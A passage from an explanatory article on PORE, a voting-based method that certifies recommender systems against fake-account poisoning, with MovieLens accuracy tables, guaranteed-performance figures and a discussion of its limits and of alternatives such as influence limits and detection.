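With two fakes, about 38% of the groups are contaminated. Film A is then guaranteed only 249 votes, while B could get as many as 440, so the guarantee for A no longer holds. Two fakes might not actually defeat film A, but the voting argument can no longer rule it out.

There are too many possible groups to train a recommender on each, so Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders and used the sample to put limits on the true vote shares. They set the limits wide enough that the chance of a wrong guarantee for any user is at most 0.1%.

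Splitting the data this way cost surprisingly little when there was no attack. The measure here is precision, the share of ten recommended films that the user had rated in data held back for testing:

| Recommender | MovieLens 100K, ordinary → PORE | MovieLens 1M, ordinary → PORE |
|---|---|---|
| Item-based | 33.1% → 33.3% | 27.0% → 26.3% |
| BPR | 35.0% → 35.2% | 32.4% → 36.3% |

Precision dropped only for the item-based recommender on the larger dataset, by 0.7 percentage points. With BPR on that dataset, the vote did better than a single recommender trained on everyone. On the smaller dataset, BPR found slightly fewer of each user's test films (17.3% instead of 18.2%).

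The guaranteed performance is much lower. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) reran PORE on MovieLens 100K and compared it with a newer method, whose guarantee applies only if each fake account rates at most ten films. The table converts the results into the average number of films, out of ten recommended, that match the user's test data.

| Fake accounts | Attack size | Guaranteed matches, PORE | Guaranteed matches, newer method |
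|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.03 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Three fakes reduce PORE's guarantee by almost three-quarters, and ten reduce it by 93%. The guarantee is a minimum that holds against every possible attack, so performance under any real attack could be far better. The starting figure of 2.03 is lower than the 3.3 that Jia and colleagues' precision implies, probably because the later study held back fewer ratings for testing, which left fewer films to match.

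### What the guarantee leaves open

PORE keeps good recommendations from disappearing, so it addresses indiscriminate attacks but not a seller's attempt to promote one product. Even if PORE guarantees that nine of Alice's ten recommendations will survive, the fake accounts could still put the kettle in the tenth place, and do the same for every other user. In the RAGAN experiments, most successes with seven accounts were in ninth or tenth place. PORE does not limit how many users could see a promoted item, which Jia and colleagues leave to future work.

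The guarantee also doesn't grow much with the size of the site if the groups grow in proportion. If each group contains 5% of all users, the chance that it includes none of ten fakes is about 60%, whether the site has a thousand users or a million. With 100 fakes, it is 0.6%. An operator can use smaller groups, but recommenders trained on very little data are less accurate. Training thousands of them also takes a lot of computation, which is why Jia and colleagues cut the number from 100,000 to 1,000 on a dataset with ten million ratings.

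Another way to limit the effect of fake accounts is to restrict how far any one account can move the predictions. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* outlines a system that does this, drawing on algorithms that limit each participant's influence and adjust the limit over time. The system has a proven bound on the damage a given number of fake accounts can do, but it also discards some of what honest users contribute.

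Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that this loss of genuine information is unavoidable. According to a summary by IGERT, a US graduate research programme, any recommender that is robust against n fake raters must in the worst case discard about log n information from each genuine one. The loss grows slowly, so going from 100 fakes to 1,000 adds only as much to the loss per genuine rater as going from 10 to 100. But it can still matter for honest users with few ratings and new products with few reviewers, because they have little information to lose.

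Detection can be combined with limits on the effect of fake accounts, as *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* proposes. If a detector catches nine of ten fake accounts among MovieLens's 943 users, PORE only has to withstand the remaining one, and in Alice's case it can. But PORE's guarantee then holds only if the detector missed no more than one fake account, which the detector doesn't guarantee.
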